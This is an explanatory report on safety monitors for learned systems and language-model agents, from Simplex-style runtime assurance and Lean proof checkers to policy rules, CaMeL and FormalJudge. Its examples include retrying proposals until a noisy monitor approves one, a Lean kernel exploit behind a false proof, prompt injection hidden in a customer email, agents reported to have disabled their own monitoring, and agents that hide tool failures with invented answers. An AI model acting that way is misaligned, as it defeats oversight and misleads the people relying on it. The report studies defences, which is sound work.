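The driving results contain a possible sign of leakage. When the network learned only from labelled symbols, it scored 60.3 on symbols and 64.8 on actions. When it also learned from the correct actions, its action score rose to 68.2, while its symbol score hardly changed, at 60.5. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would better accuracy on the few symbols that matter most to the rules, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish the two.

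Engineers can limit leakage by rounding each value to yes or no before the next component uses it, but this removes information about uncertainty that a monitor often needs. If the network gives a 40% chance of a pedestrian, rounding that to "no" would be reckless. Using fixed rules instead of a learned planner also limits leakage, because the rules can't learn a hidden meaning for the difference between 0.81 and 0.83. But the network can still shift its values to suit the rules.

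The gap is wider when a system is designed to pass other information alongside the symbols. The last design in the driving table combines 21 readable symbols with unlabeled values, and both affect the action. It scored well on symbols and actions, but a log of the symbols would omit part of what determined each action. Waymo's driving model raises the same concern because its readable outputs accompany embeddings.

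In some designs, the symbols don't need to affect the decision. One of the three designs in the 2023 experiments uses semantic loss, which applies the rules only as a penalty during training. After training, the network produces the symbols and the decision as separate outputs. It could output the symbol for a pedestrian along with a decision to go, particularly in a situation unlike its training data.

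An auditor can test whether the symbols determine the system's decisions by changing one part at a time. If the auditor changes "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" on a clear road and the car still goes, the symbol probably didn't determine the decision. The auditor can also keep the symbols fixed and swap in the embeddings from another scene. If the decision changes, it depends on something outside the readable log. These tests can reveal a hidden influence, but passing a few doesn't rule one out.

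Runtime assurance has an advantage for auditing. If a monitor consists of fixed rules and receives only the listed symbols, the rules and a log of those symbols fully explain why it allowed or blocked an action. They don't explain why the proposer suggested the action, but an auditor who wants to know whether the monitor applied the safety rules may not need that.

### Can a person find the error?

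A complete and accurate log can still be too long for a person to review. Recording 21 symbols per frame at ten frames a second produces 756,000 values an hour. Auditors therefore need tools that pick out the moments when a decision changed, a rule blocked an action, or the network's confidence was low.

Readable names can also mislead. Marconato and colleagues note in their review that people are likely to assume a symbol means what its name suggests, because that is how ordinary programs work. An auditor who reads "stopped: red light" has no obvious reason to question it. The experiments on shortcuts scored networks against labelled data and did not test whether people would notice the errors. Schuler plans to ask people whether they understand the contracts as they walk through a system's design. Their answers would be useful, but understanding a contract is easier than spotting a false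 log entry.

A better test would be to give people logs from two networks, one correct and one with swapped symbols, and ask them which they would trust. They might have no way to tell from the logs alone, but the swap would be easy to see if they also had the camera images. A useful log should therefore keep at least a sample of the original images.

A small sample can reveal a consistent swap. Suppose 5% of the car's stops are for a pedestrian with no red light. An auditor who checks 60 random stops against the images has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these, and the network will have mislabelled it. For an error that affects one stop in 10,000, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 stops for the same chance.

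## Does the guarantee survive a more capable learned part?

The safety proof for Simplex holds for any proposer, so engineers can replace the neural network without redoing the proof. But the proof assumes the monitor's check is always right. Many monitors rely on noisy measurements or a learned estimate of risk, and they sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. Wan and colleagues showed that whether the guarantee still holds for these monitors depends on which error rate the engineers have controlled.

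### Trying until something gets through

Suppose a drone is searching a collapsed building and needs a gap wide enough to fly through. A learned planner proposes a gap, and a monitor measures it and approves or refuses it. The measurements are noisy, and engineers have set the threshold so that when a gap is too narrow, the monitor approves it at most 5% of the time.

One room has ten gaps, all barely too narrow. Each time the monitor refuses one, the planner proposes another. If the measurement errors are independent, the monitor refuses all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it approves at least one with probability of about 0.40. With 50 such gaps, that probability rises to about 0.92. In general, also assuming independent errors, if the monitor wrongly approves each unsafe proposal with probability α, it approves at least one of *k* with probability 1 − (1 − α)^*k*.

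Each time the planner retries after a refusal, the monitor has another chance to wrongly approve a gap, even if the planner has no information about the monitor and no objective of defeating it. Wan and colleagues point out that modern planners normally retry after a refusal, or generate many candidates and use one that passes. The 5% figure is accurate for any single gap, but not for the one the drone flies through, because the planner keeps trying gaps until the monitor approves one.

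The result changes if the errors are related. A miscalibrated sensor might overstate every width by the same amount, so that either all the gaps pass or none do, and retrying makes no difference. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and their probabilities add up.

| Unsafe proposals | Errors always coincide | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
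| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

These figures are for a room with no safe gap. The first approved gap would be too narrow only 5% of the time if half the gaps were wide enough, the monitor approved 95% of those, and the planner tried gaps in random order. Retrying is most dangerous when every gap is unsafe, which is also when the monitor's refusal matters most. It is also dangerous if the planner tends to pick unsafe gaps, for example because they lie on the shortest route.

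Engineers could compensate with a stricter test. If the planner makes ten proposals, an error rate of 0.5% per proposal keeps the total error rate at or below 5%, however the errors are related. But if a newer planner makes 1,000 proposals, the test needs an error rate of 0.005% per proposal to keep the same limit. The engineers would have to recalibrate the monitor for each new planner, which the split was supposed to make unnecessary.

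### Approving a set of actions

To fix this, the monitor certifies a whole set of actions, and engineers control the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. An action counts as safe here if it keeps the system within its limits and leaves the fallback able to take over. If the proposer picks an action in the set, the system carries it out. Otherwise the fallback acts.

In the drone's case, the monitor measures every gap in the room, subtracts a margin from each measurement and lists the gaps that are still wide enough. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A margin of 3.3 centimetres keeps the error rate for a single gap at 5%. To keep the chance of any mistake on the list at 5%, the monitor needs a margin of about 5.2 centimetres for ten gaps and 6.2 for 50. The larger margin rules out a few gaps that are in fact wide enough. But repeated attempts by the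 planner don't raise the chance of a mistake, since a gap that isn't on the list stays off it. This assumes that the monitor doesn't measure again after every refusal. The margin depends on the number of gaps in the room, which doesn't change when engineers install a new planner.

Wan and colleagues prove that this is exactly the right error rate to control. The worst possible planner is given the list and the true width of every gap, and picks a gap that is too narrow whenever the list contains one. No planner can do more damage, because none can choose a gap that isn't on the list. The probability that the worst planner gets an unsafe proposal carried out therefore equals the probability that the list contains one.

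Controlling that probability is thus necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe proposals that covers every proposer. It isn't necessary for safety in general, since an action the monitor couldn't certify may be harmless.

Simplex monitors, barrier filters and shields already work with sets. Retrying doesn't weaken them if they have the true state and a correct model. It can weaken monitors that score one proposal at a time using a learned critic, a random simulation or a statistical test.

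### Adding up the risk

For a whole run, Wan and colleagues bound the probability that the system ever breaks its safety limits by

Γ + Σε*ₜ* + η.

- Γ is the probability that, at any point in the run, the true state lies outside the range of states the monitor considers possible.
- ε*ₜ* is the probability that, at step *t*, the monitor's calculation approves an action that is not safe in every state in that range. The sum covers all the steps.
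- η is the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work as the engineers believed.

The bound holds because the system stays within its limits if none of these failures occurs. In that case, the true state is always within the monitor's range, and every approved action is safe throughout that range, so it is safe in the true state. Whenever the fallback takes over, it starts from a state it can handle. A violation therefore requires at least one of the failures, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their probabilities.

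None of the terms in the bound depends on the proposer, so the bound stays the same even if engineers replace the proposer halfway through a run with one built to cause harm. A bad proposer triggers the fallback more often, which means the system gets less done.

The middle term can easily dominate. Suppose that for a one-hour drive Γ is 1 in 10,000 and η is 1 in 100,000, and that the monitor's calculation goes wrong once in a million decisions. At ten decisions a second, the drive involves 36,000 decisions, so the middle term is 3.6%, over 300 times the other two combined. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a calculation that has no randomness and approves only actions that are safe across the whole range. This makes the middle term zero and lowers the bound to about 0.011%.

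### Conditions on everything else

The theorem lets engineers change the proposer freely because it puts strict conditions on the rest of the system.

For the guarantee to survive a more capable learned part, the design-time argument must hold for every proposer, including the worst. Failure rates measured with the old proposer don't establish this. For Guardrails, the monitor on the X-62, η might be larger with a fast-acting neural network than the flights with human pilots suggested.

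The same applies to Γ, and this is a more serious difficulty for learned perception. Suppose engineers calibrate a pedestrian detector on drives by a cautious planner that keeps well away from parked lorries. A more capable planner passes close to them, so pedestrians now appear from behind lorries at short range, which was rare in the test data. The detector and monitor are unchanged, but the detector's stated error bound may no longer hold. Wan and colleagues say that a bound calibrated on one system's behaviour doesn't by itself cover others, whereas a bound that follows from fixed physical limits on sensor noise does. Engineers can therefore replace the planner without repeating the safety argument only if the perception bound was already valid for any style of driving, which is hard to show for a neural network whose errors depend on the scene.

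The guarantee also requires every command from the proposer to pass through the monitor. Suppose 10% of commands are unsafe, and a software flaw lets 1% of all commands reach the motors unchecked. If the flaw is equally likely to let through safe and unsafe commands, one command in a thousand is both unsafe and unchecked. The theorem sets no limit on the share of unsafe commands, because it applies to any proposer, however bad.

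Finally, the monitor must not relax its check because the proposer reports high confidence, even if the proposer has been right for months. A proposer that always reported full confidence would never be checked, and a network that was merely overconfident would escape checks in the same way. The monitor can safely use the proposer's scores as long as they can only shrink the certified set. For instance, the drone's monitor could drop gaps from its list that the planner scores poorly. The rule-based guard for the end-to-end driver TFv6 doesn't clearly meet this condition, since it checked a narrower area when the driver's planned path swerved around an obstacle.

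### Several monitors

The theorem covers a single monitor on the only path to action. Suppose instead that two valves, each with its own monitor, fill a 100-litre tank, and that each valve can add 6 litres before it closes. At 93 litres, each monitor calculates that its own valve will bring the tank to 99, and approves. If both valves open, the tank overflows, because each calculation left out the water from the other valve.

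A monitor could allow for a second monitor if it could predict what the second would do, but that depends on what the second observes and how it would respond to events the first can't see. Control theorists described this problem for decentralised controllers in 2000. Wan and colleagues say a theorem for several monitors would need new risk calculations.

Engineers can avoid the problem by putting both valves under one monitor. They can also set each monitor to block its valve from opening above 87 litres, in case the other valve opens too, but this wastes capacity. The waste grows with the number of channels, and a software agent with access to email, files and payments has many channels.

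### Proof checkers

Of the monitors in use, programs that check mathematical proofs come closest to meeting these conditions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the system mathematicians use most for this. People or AI systems write a proof in Lean's language, and a comparatively small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

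In a proof assistant, whoever writes the proof is the proposer, and the kernel, which checks it, is the monitor. The fallback is to leave the theorem unproved, which is always available and harms no one. The kernel receives the whole proof as input, so it doesn't depend on sensors. It also returns the same result for the same proof every time, so an author gains nothing by resubmitting a rejected proof.

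The proposers that write proofs have become far more capable. Hales recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. Accepting a proof still means checking each step against fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

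On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

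Checking the proof took little time, according to a log in Sutherland's (2026) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. One checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, accepted it in under 28 minutes on 80. Older versions of two checkers didn't support one construction in the proof and returned no verdict, as a monitor should when it can't assess something.

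The checkers verified the proof without an explanation of why it works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft of such an explanation for human readers. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before they had a full account of the argument.

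Even here, engineers had to make sure that the proposer could not bypass the checker. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it is being built, so a malicious file could take over the machine and fake the result. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with potentially malicious ones. For these, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in an isolated sandbox, exports it as plain data and checks the data outside the sandbox. The final checks on the Riemann proof ran on an export of this kind.

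### A false proof that passed

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which exploited a missing check in the kernel, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug. The developers posted a fix an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

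This kind of error is systematic. A kernel with a bug accepts the same false proof every time. People writing proofs in the ordinary way would not have run into this bug, because triggering it required sending definitions directly to the kernel. But the worst-case proposer in the theorem always finds such a proof, and AI systems are getting closer to that worst case. "AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in our software," de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. So a checker that was reliable for decades of human work could become unreliable without any change to its code.

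Some people suggested restricting the programming features that made the exploit possible. De Moura rejected this because the kernel must reject bad proofs even when an untrusted part builds them. An attacker could skip those features and write the compiled file directly.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) instead questioned whether storing complete proofs for a second check was worth the memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. But within days, an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity helped find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker evidently helps, as long as people keep it up to date and its bugs differ from those of the first.

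Lean's developers then verified the monitor itself. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Bugs could remain in the software that translates con-leche into machine code, so the developers used AI to produce con-ron, a version in another programming language, and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the guarantee still depends on an unverified program.

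Claude therefore helped produce both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted it. This would be a concern if con-leche had been the only checker, but the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof.

### What people still have to check

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. This is quick for the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the Lean statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. A reader can learn what the 17 million lines prove by examining only that statement and the definitions behind it.

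Small mistakes in a formal statement are still easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous because the kernel will accept a proof of that statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann hypothesis.

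Other statements take much more work to read. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had proved it.

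Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the paper's main one. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results that autumn, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. For one paper about a conjecture from 1960, the code's main theorem was a corollary in the paper.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in the text. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the Lean check isn't evidence that the written argument is correct.

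How much people must read therefore depends on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The Riemann proof is such a favourable case because its statement is one line long and experts have vetted it. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means to drive well or run an office responsibly.

### Proposers that can affect their surroundings

An exported proof is only data. It can't edit the kernel, rewrite the statement in Mathlib or change the evidence the kernel uses. A car's planner, by contrast, chooses where to drive and so affects what the sensors pick up next. A software agent may have access to the computer that stores the monitor's rules, settings or logs.

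The theorem assumes a worst-case proposer that has unlimited knowledge, including the true state of the world, but can only submit proposals. So the bound stays the same if a new model is better at planning or even deception, but it no longer applies if there is a way around the monitor and the new model is better at finding it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them during routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Engineers therefore have to build the system so that the model can only submit proposals, rather than assume that it can't do anything else.

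A hypervisor separated the rover's neural controller from its safety functions. For a software agent, engineers can run the monitor under an account that the agent can't modify, and give only the monitor the passwords needed for outside actions. They need to repeat this part of the safety argument whenever they give the agent a new tool or permission, even if the model and the monitor stay the same.

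## How much of a language-model agent's conduct can symbolic rules govern?

Even a monitor that must approve every action of a software agent can enforce only what people manage to write down as rules. A refund agent for an online shop is a convenient test case because its actions are simple, its mistakes cost money, and shops already have refund policies.

### From request to refund

A customer tells a language-model agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, finds that the kettle cost €80 and arrived 12 days ago, and proposes a call to the refund tool with the order, the amount and the account to pay as arguments. A language model chose the tool and the arguments, but the proposal is structured data, so an ordinary program can check it before any money is sent.

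A rule can restrict which tools the agent has. If it has no tool for changing prices, no email can get it to change one. A rule can also check a tool's arguments, such as whether an amount is more than the price, or the order of steps, such as whether the customer logged in before the agent opened the order. It can also check where a value came from. An account number from the shop's payment records deserves more trust than one from an email, even if both have the right number of digits.

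One rule can combine several of these checks:

```
before issue_refund(order, amount, account):
    allow if all of these hold:
        order.customer is the logged-in customer
        order.delivered is at most 30 days ago
        amount + order.refunded_so_far <= order.price
        account is the one that paid for the order
        amount <= 100, or a manager has approved this refund
    otherwise block, and report which condition failed
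```

The rule allows the kettle refund. If the model enters €800 by mistake, or follows instructions in an email to pay a stranger's account, the rule blocks the refund, however confident the model is.

Now suppose the shop gives refunds only for items that were faulty on arrival. The customer has sent a photo of a cracked kettle, which may have cracked in the post or when the customer dropped it. The rule can't check this requirement, because no record shows when the kettle cracked. Engineers could add a field called "faulty on arrival", but a person or a program would have to fill it in. If a language model fills it in from the photo, the new condition is only as reliable as the model's reading of the photo.

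### What share of written policies can rules enforce?

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how often policies are enforceable. It reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for the safety and security of agents that use tools. In 49, the agent received no safety policy. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five stated general rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

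Hong and colleagues then went through two of those five policies sentence by sentence, one for an airline's booking agent (τ²-Bench) and one for a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench). They added a third for an assistant that handles medical records (MedAgentBench), which language models wrote because that benchmark had no safety policy. For each requirement, they asked whether any of six kinds of rule could enforce it. The examples below apply the six kinds to the refund agent.

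| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation (checking a tool call against records) | The refund does not exceed the price |
| Schema constraint | The agent's output is a valid tool call or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | No other tool works until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Other customers' data never reaches the agent |
| User confirmation | A program shows the refund details and waits for the customer to confirm |
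| Response template | The customer gets a fixed confirmation text instead of one the model wrote |

Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Simple checks were enough for all but five of the 93, which needed temporal logic or information flow.

The 74% is an average over three policies. People wrote two of them, and for those two the share of enforceable requirements was 86%. The third, a medical policy, did not come from a hospital. The average also counts every requirement equally, whether it concerns a greeting or a drug dose. "Enforceable" means only that somebody could write the rule. Ten of the medical requirements called for expert knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the proper dosage units for different medicines, so the team left them out of its experiments.

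In those experiments, agents worked with and without the rules. The agents had the full policy in their instructions either way.

| Test | Runs with a violation, no rules | Tasks completed, no rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
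| Medical records, manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the rules on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because a violation was defined as a call that the rules would block. The effect on task completion is more informative, since one would expect the rules to reduce it. Completion rose in every comparison, though the increases on the 50 airline tasks could be chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that learns why a call failed can try a permitted one instead of finishing with the wrong result.

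The table also shows that better models break fewer rules, and current models are better than GPT-5. The case for rules still holds, because a low average violation rate is little assurance to a company that can't tolerate one leaked patient database, particularly when users are trying to manipulate the agent.

Some of the design's checks needed extra information, so Hong and colleagues added a parameter for the agent to fill in. The airline's cancellation tool, for instance, compares a customer ID from the agent with the ticket owner's ID. A manipulated agent could pass the check by entering the owner's ID on a stranger's behalf. Taking the ID from the login session, as the refund rule does, would close that gap.

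### A rule language for different agents

Hong and colleagues built their checks into each tool. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such rules for many kinds of agent. A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response, which can be to stop, ask the user, take a preset action or have the model reconsider. For example, when a household robot is about to pour something, one rule stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. That rule prevented 96 risky scenarios, including pouring water on a laptop.

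With the rules on, the robot carried out no hazardous instructions, compared with as many as 79% in one category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a driving simulator, rules from an earlier project kept the car within the law in all eight scenarios. The rule checks took a few milliseconds, while the robot and coding agents took 10 to 25 seconds per run.

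The coding agent was a harder case. It received 750 risky instructions and wrote 422 programs in response, of which the rules flagged 333. Most of the unflagged programs didn't contain the risky code the instruction had asked for. But people who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. The results are therefore good evidence that the rule language can express those risks, but weaker evidence that engineers would have anticipated them.

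Rules are also harder to enforce on a tool that runs code than on the refund tool. A refund's effect follows from its three arguments. A code tool takes any program the agent writes as its argument, and a program can delete a file in many ways. A rule that looks for the usual delete command will miss the others. Rules are therefore much more effective when tools are narrow, but an agent with only narrow tools can do less.

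### Tracking where data came from

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A customer's email to the shop might contain an instruction, written in white on a white background, to refund every purchase to a new account. A model that reads the policy and the email together may follow either.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates planning from reading outside text, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. A privileged language model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the emails and documents. It has no tools and can only return values, such as an order number. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels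 and allows or denies the call.

The hidden instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the email. It can still corrupt a value, for instance by making the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. A policy that allows refunds only to accounts from the payment records would then stop the call. But if the plan refunds any kettle that the quarantined model describes as broken, the email could cause a false description, and the policy would allow the refund because the account and the amount are both valid.

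*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the resulting drop in completed tasks as "comparatively modest".

Nikolaou and colleagues, who are not at DeepMind, ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. In 22 others, the policies allowed the plan but it didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that a better planner would often fix. At least 17 more failed because the policies blocked a harmless plan. They didn't run the model without CaMeL, so the results don't show how many more tasks it would have completed without the defence.

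Symbolic rules can block harmless plans. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Anyone can write in the channel, so the address counts as untrusted, and a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients forbids the request. The agent could ask the user to confirm the address, which is reasonable if it doesn't have to ask often.

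### Rules about a whole process

CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it can't naturally express a requirement such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any of it runs. It turns the plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through them. For the refund agent, one requirement might be:

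Always (refund issued ⇒ eventually confirmation sent).

If some path breaks the requirement, the model checker returns that path and the language model revises the plan. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had made unsafe, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Because they chose requirements beyond CaMeL's capabilities, the result illustrates what each system can express but is weak evidence of how often either fails in practice. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies, because some depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can currently read a file.

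Some industries already have formal models of their processes. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes letting such a model, instead of the language model, determine which step may come next. When a drug factory finds a contaminated batch, the agent would classify the problem as minor, major or critical, and a critical rating would automatically require a report to the regulator. The process model can guarantee that nobody skips an approval and that the investigator isn't also the approver, but not that the rating is right or that the proposed fix addresses the root cause. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments.

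Other requirements cover several agents at once. In an example from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), two agents share a budget of $100,000. If one spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, each purchase is within the budget but the total exceeds it, as in the problem of the two water valves. Sterling's design sends every proposal to a central program that has access to the whole state, commits only changes that satisfy all the declared limits, and logs each decision. Sterling proves that the limits, as specified, hold whatever the agents propose.

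Commercial versions of these ideas exist. According to Sterling, engineers at the payments company Cash App independently built a nearly identical design for financial compliance, and Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a governance layer that monitors agents' behaviour. Sterling reports no measurements of how well these systems work, so the examples are stronger evidence that companies want such systems than that the systems are effective.

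### When a language model supplies the facts

The refund rule uses facts from a database. Many other requirements have no database to supply the facts, so a language model has to turn ordinary text into facts, rules or both.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, do both in order to judge what an agent has done. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. A language model breaks the request into small factual questions. A program reads some answers directly from the booking records, and the model supplies the rest. The model then writes the requirements as formulas in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and a solver checks them:

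- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which holds
- if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which fails

The solver correctly rejects the trip, but the second formula doesn't match the request. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, and the formula requires only that it start no earlier. Under that formula, the solver would correctly accept a stay starting on 20 March, which would leave the user with nowhere to sleep for four nights.

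A solver proves that its verdict is right if the facts and formulas it was given are right. It can't detect false facts, and because it has no access to the original request, it can't detect that a formula has changed the request's meaning. Suppose a verdict depends on five facts, and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five facts are right about 90% of the time. With 15 facts, the figure falls to about 74%, though some false facts won't change the verdict.

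The measured results are consistent with this. The table shows the range of accuracy across seven agents. Both kinds of judge used Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model.

| Benchmark | Language model alone | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 53–72% | 72–84% |
| VitaBench (users' constraints) | 59–74% | 64–82% |
| Deceivers (made-up results) | 61–71% | 90–97% |

FormalJudge was better throughout, but it was still wrong in 3% to 36% of cases. Zhou and colleagues trace the remaining errors mainly to the two translation steps, which split the request into constraints and extract the facts. On the first two benchmarks, the "correct" answers also came from language models, so the scores measure agreement with other models. On VitaBench, another language model combined the solver's result with a separate judgement, so the solver's result alone didn't determine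 the verdict.

The Deceivers results are the most convincing because the experimenters broke the agents' tools themselves, so they knew the truth when they checked whether the agents admitted the failure. In one case, an agent couldn't open a PDF about media ethics but wrote a polished memo on the three dilemmas it supposedly contained. When the language model judged the case by itself, it rated the agent honest. FormalJudge asked narrow questions and applied the rule that an agent is deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing a problem. Even a model with 7 billion parameters could answer these questions well enough to catch over 90% of deceptions by a model ten times its size.

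The solver may not account for much of the improvement. Once the three facts are known, an ordinary "if" statement gives the same verdict as a mathematical proof. The improvement probably comes mostly from asking small questions instead of one large one. Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with a model that wrote its own checking scripts in Python, but their main results don't include a version that asked the same questions and combined the answers in ordinary code. Solvers are more useful when many conditions interact, or when engineers want to know whether two policies can ever conflict.

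They also describe the design as immune to persuasion, which seems too strong. The solver can't be persuaded, but a language model decides whether the agent's report discloses a problem, and a cleverly worded report might mislead that model.

### When a language model writes the rules

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, which is much older than today's models, write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and kept the simulated car within the law in five of eight scenarios. On the robot's tasks, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71% of the risky actions.

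Some rules were too broad. When told to prevent harmful pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Other rules were too narrow. One protected only the system files that appeared in the examples, and another limited the car's speed in fog only in the fast lane. Newer models surely make fewer such mistakes, but any author given a vague requirement still has to guess what the rule should cover.

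Nikolaou and colleagues have the language model pick from ten templates, such as "B is allowed only after A", instead of writing formulas itself. A program then fills in the logic and rejects references to tools that don't exist. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still pick the wrong template.

Drafting rules is a safer job for a language model than supplying facts. A rule is short, and a person can read it and test it on old cases before it takes effect. The model has to supply facts for every action, perhaps thousands of times a day, so nobody can check them all. A bad rule that gets past review fails the same way every time, which makes it easier to find. The high soundness of Amazon's checker for chatbot answers suggests that translation into logic can be quite reliable when experts have vetted the policy in advance and the system can abstain.

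### Are three layers required?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks, however good, can make an agent safe. In their example, a care-home robot must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. An operational layer uses the sensors to check whether the robot is in conditions it is certified for, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure. A functional layer controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

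Each layer has a contract that holds with some probability, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*_U, *p*_O and *p*_F, the chance that all of them hold is at least

*p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2.

If each of the three layers' guarantees holds with 99% probability, all three hold together with at least 97% probability, so up to 30 plans in every 1,000 could go wrong. Engineers who know how the failures are related can calculate the exact figure by multiplying the probability that the user guarantee holds (*p*_U), the probability that the operational guarantee holds given the user guarantee, and the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both.

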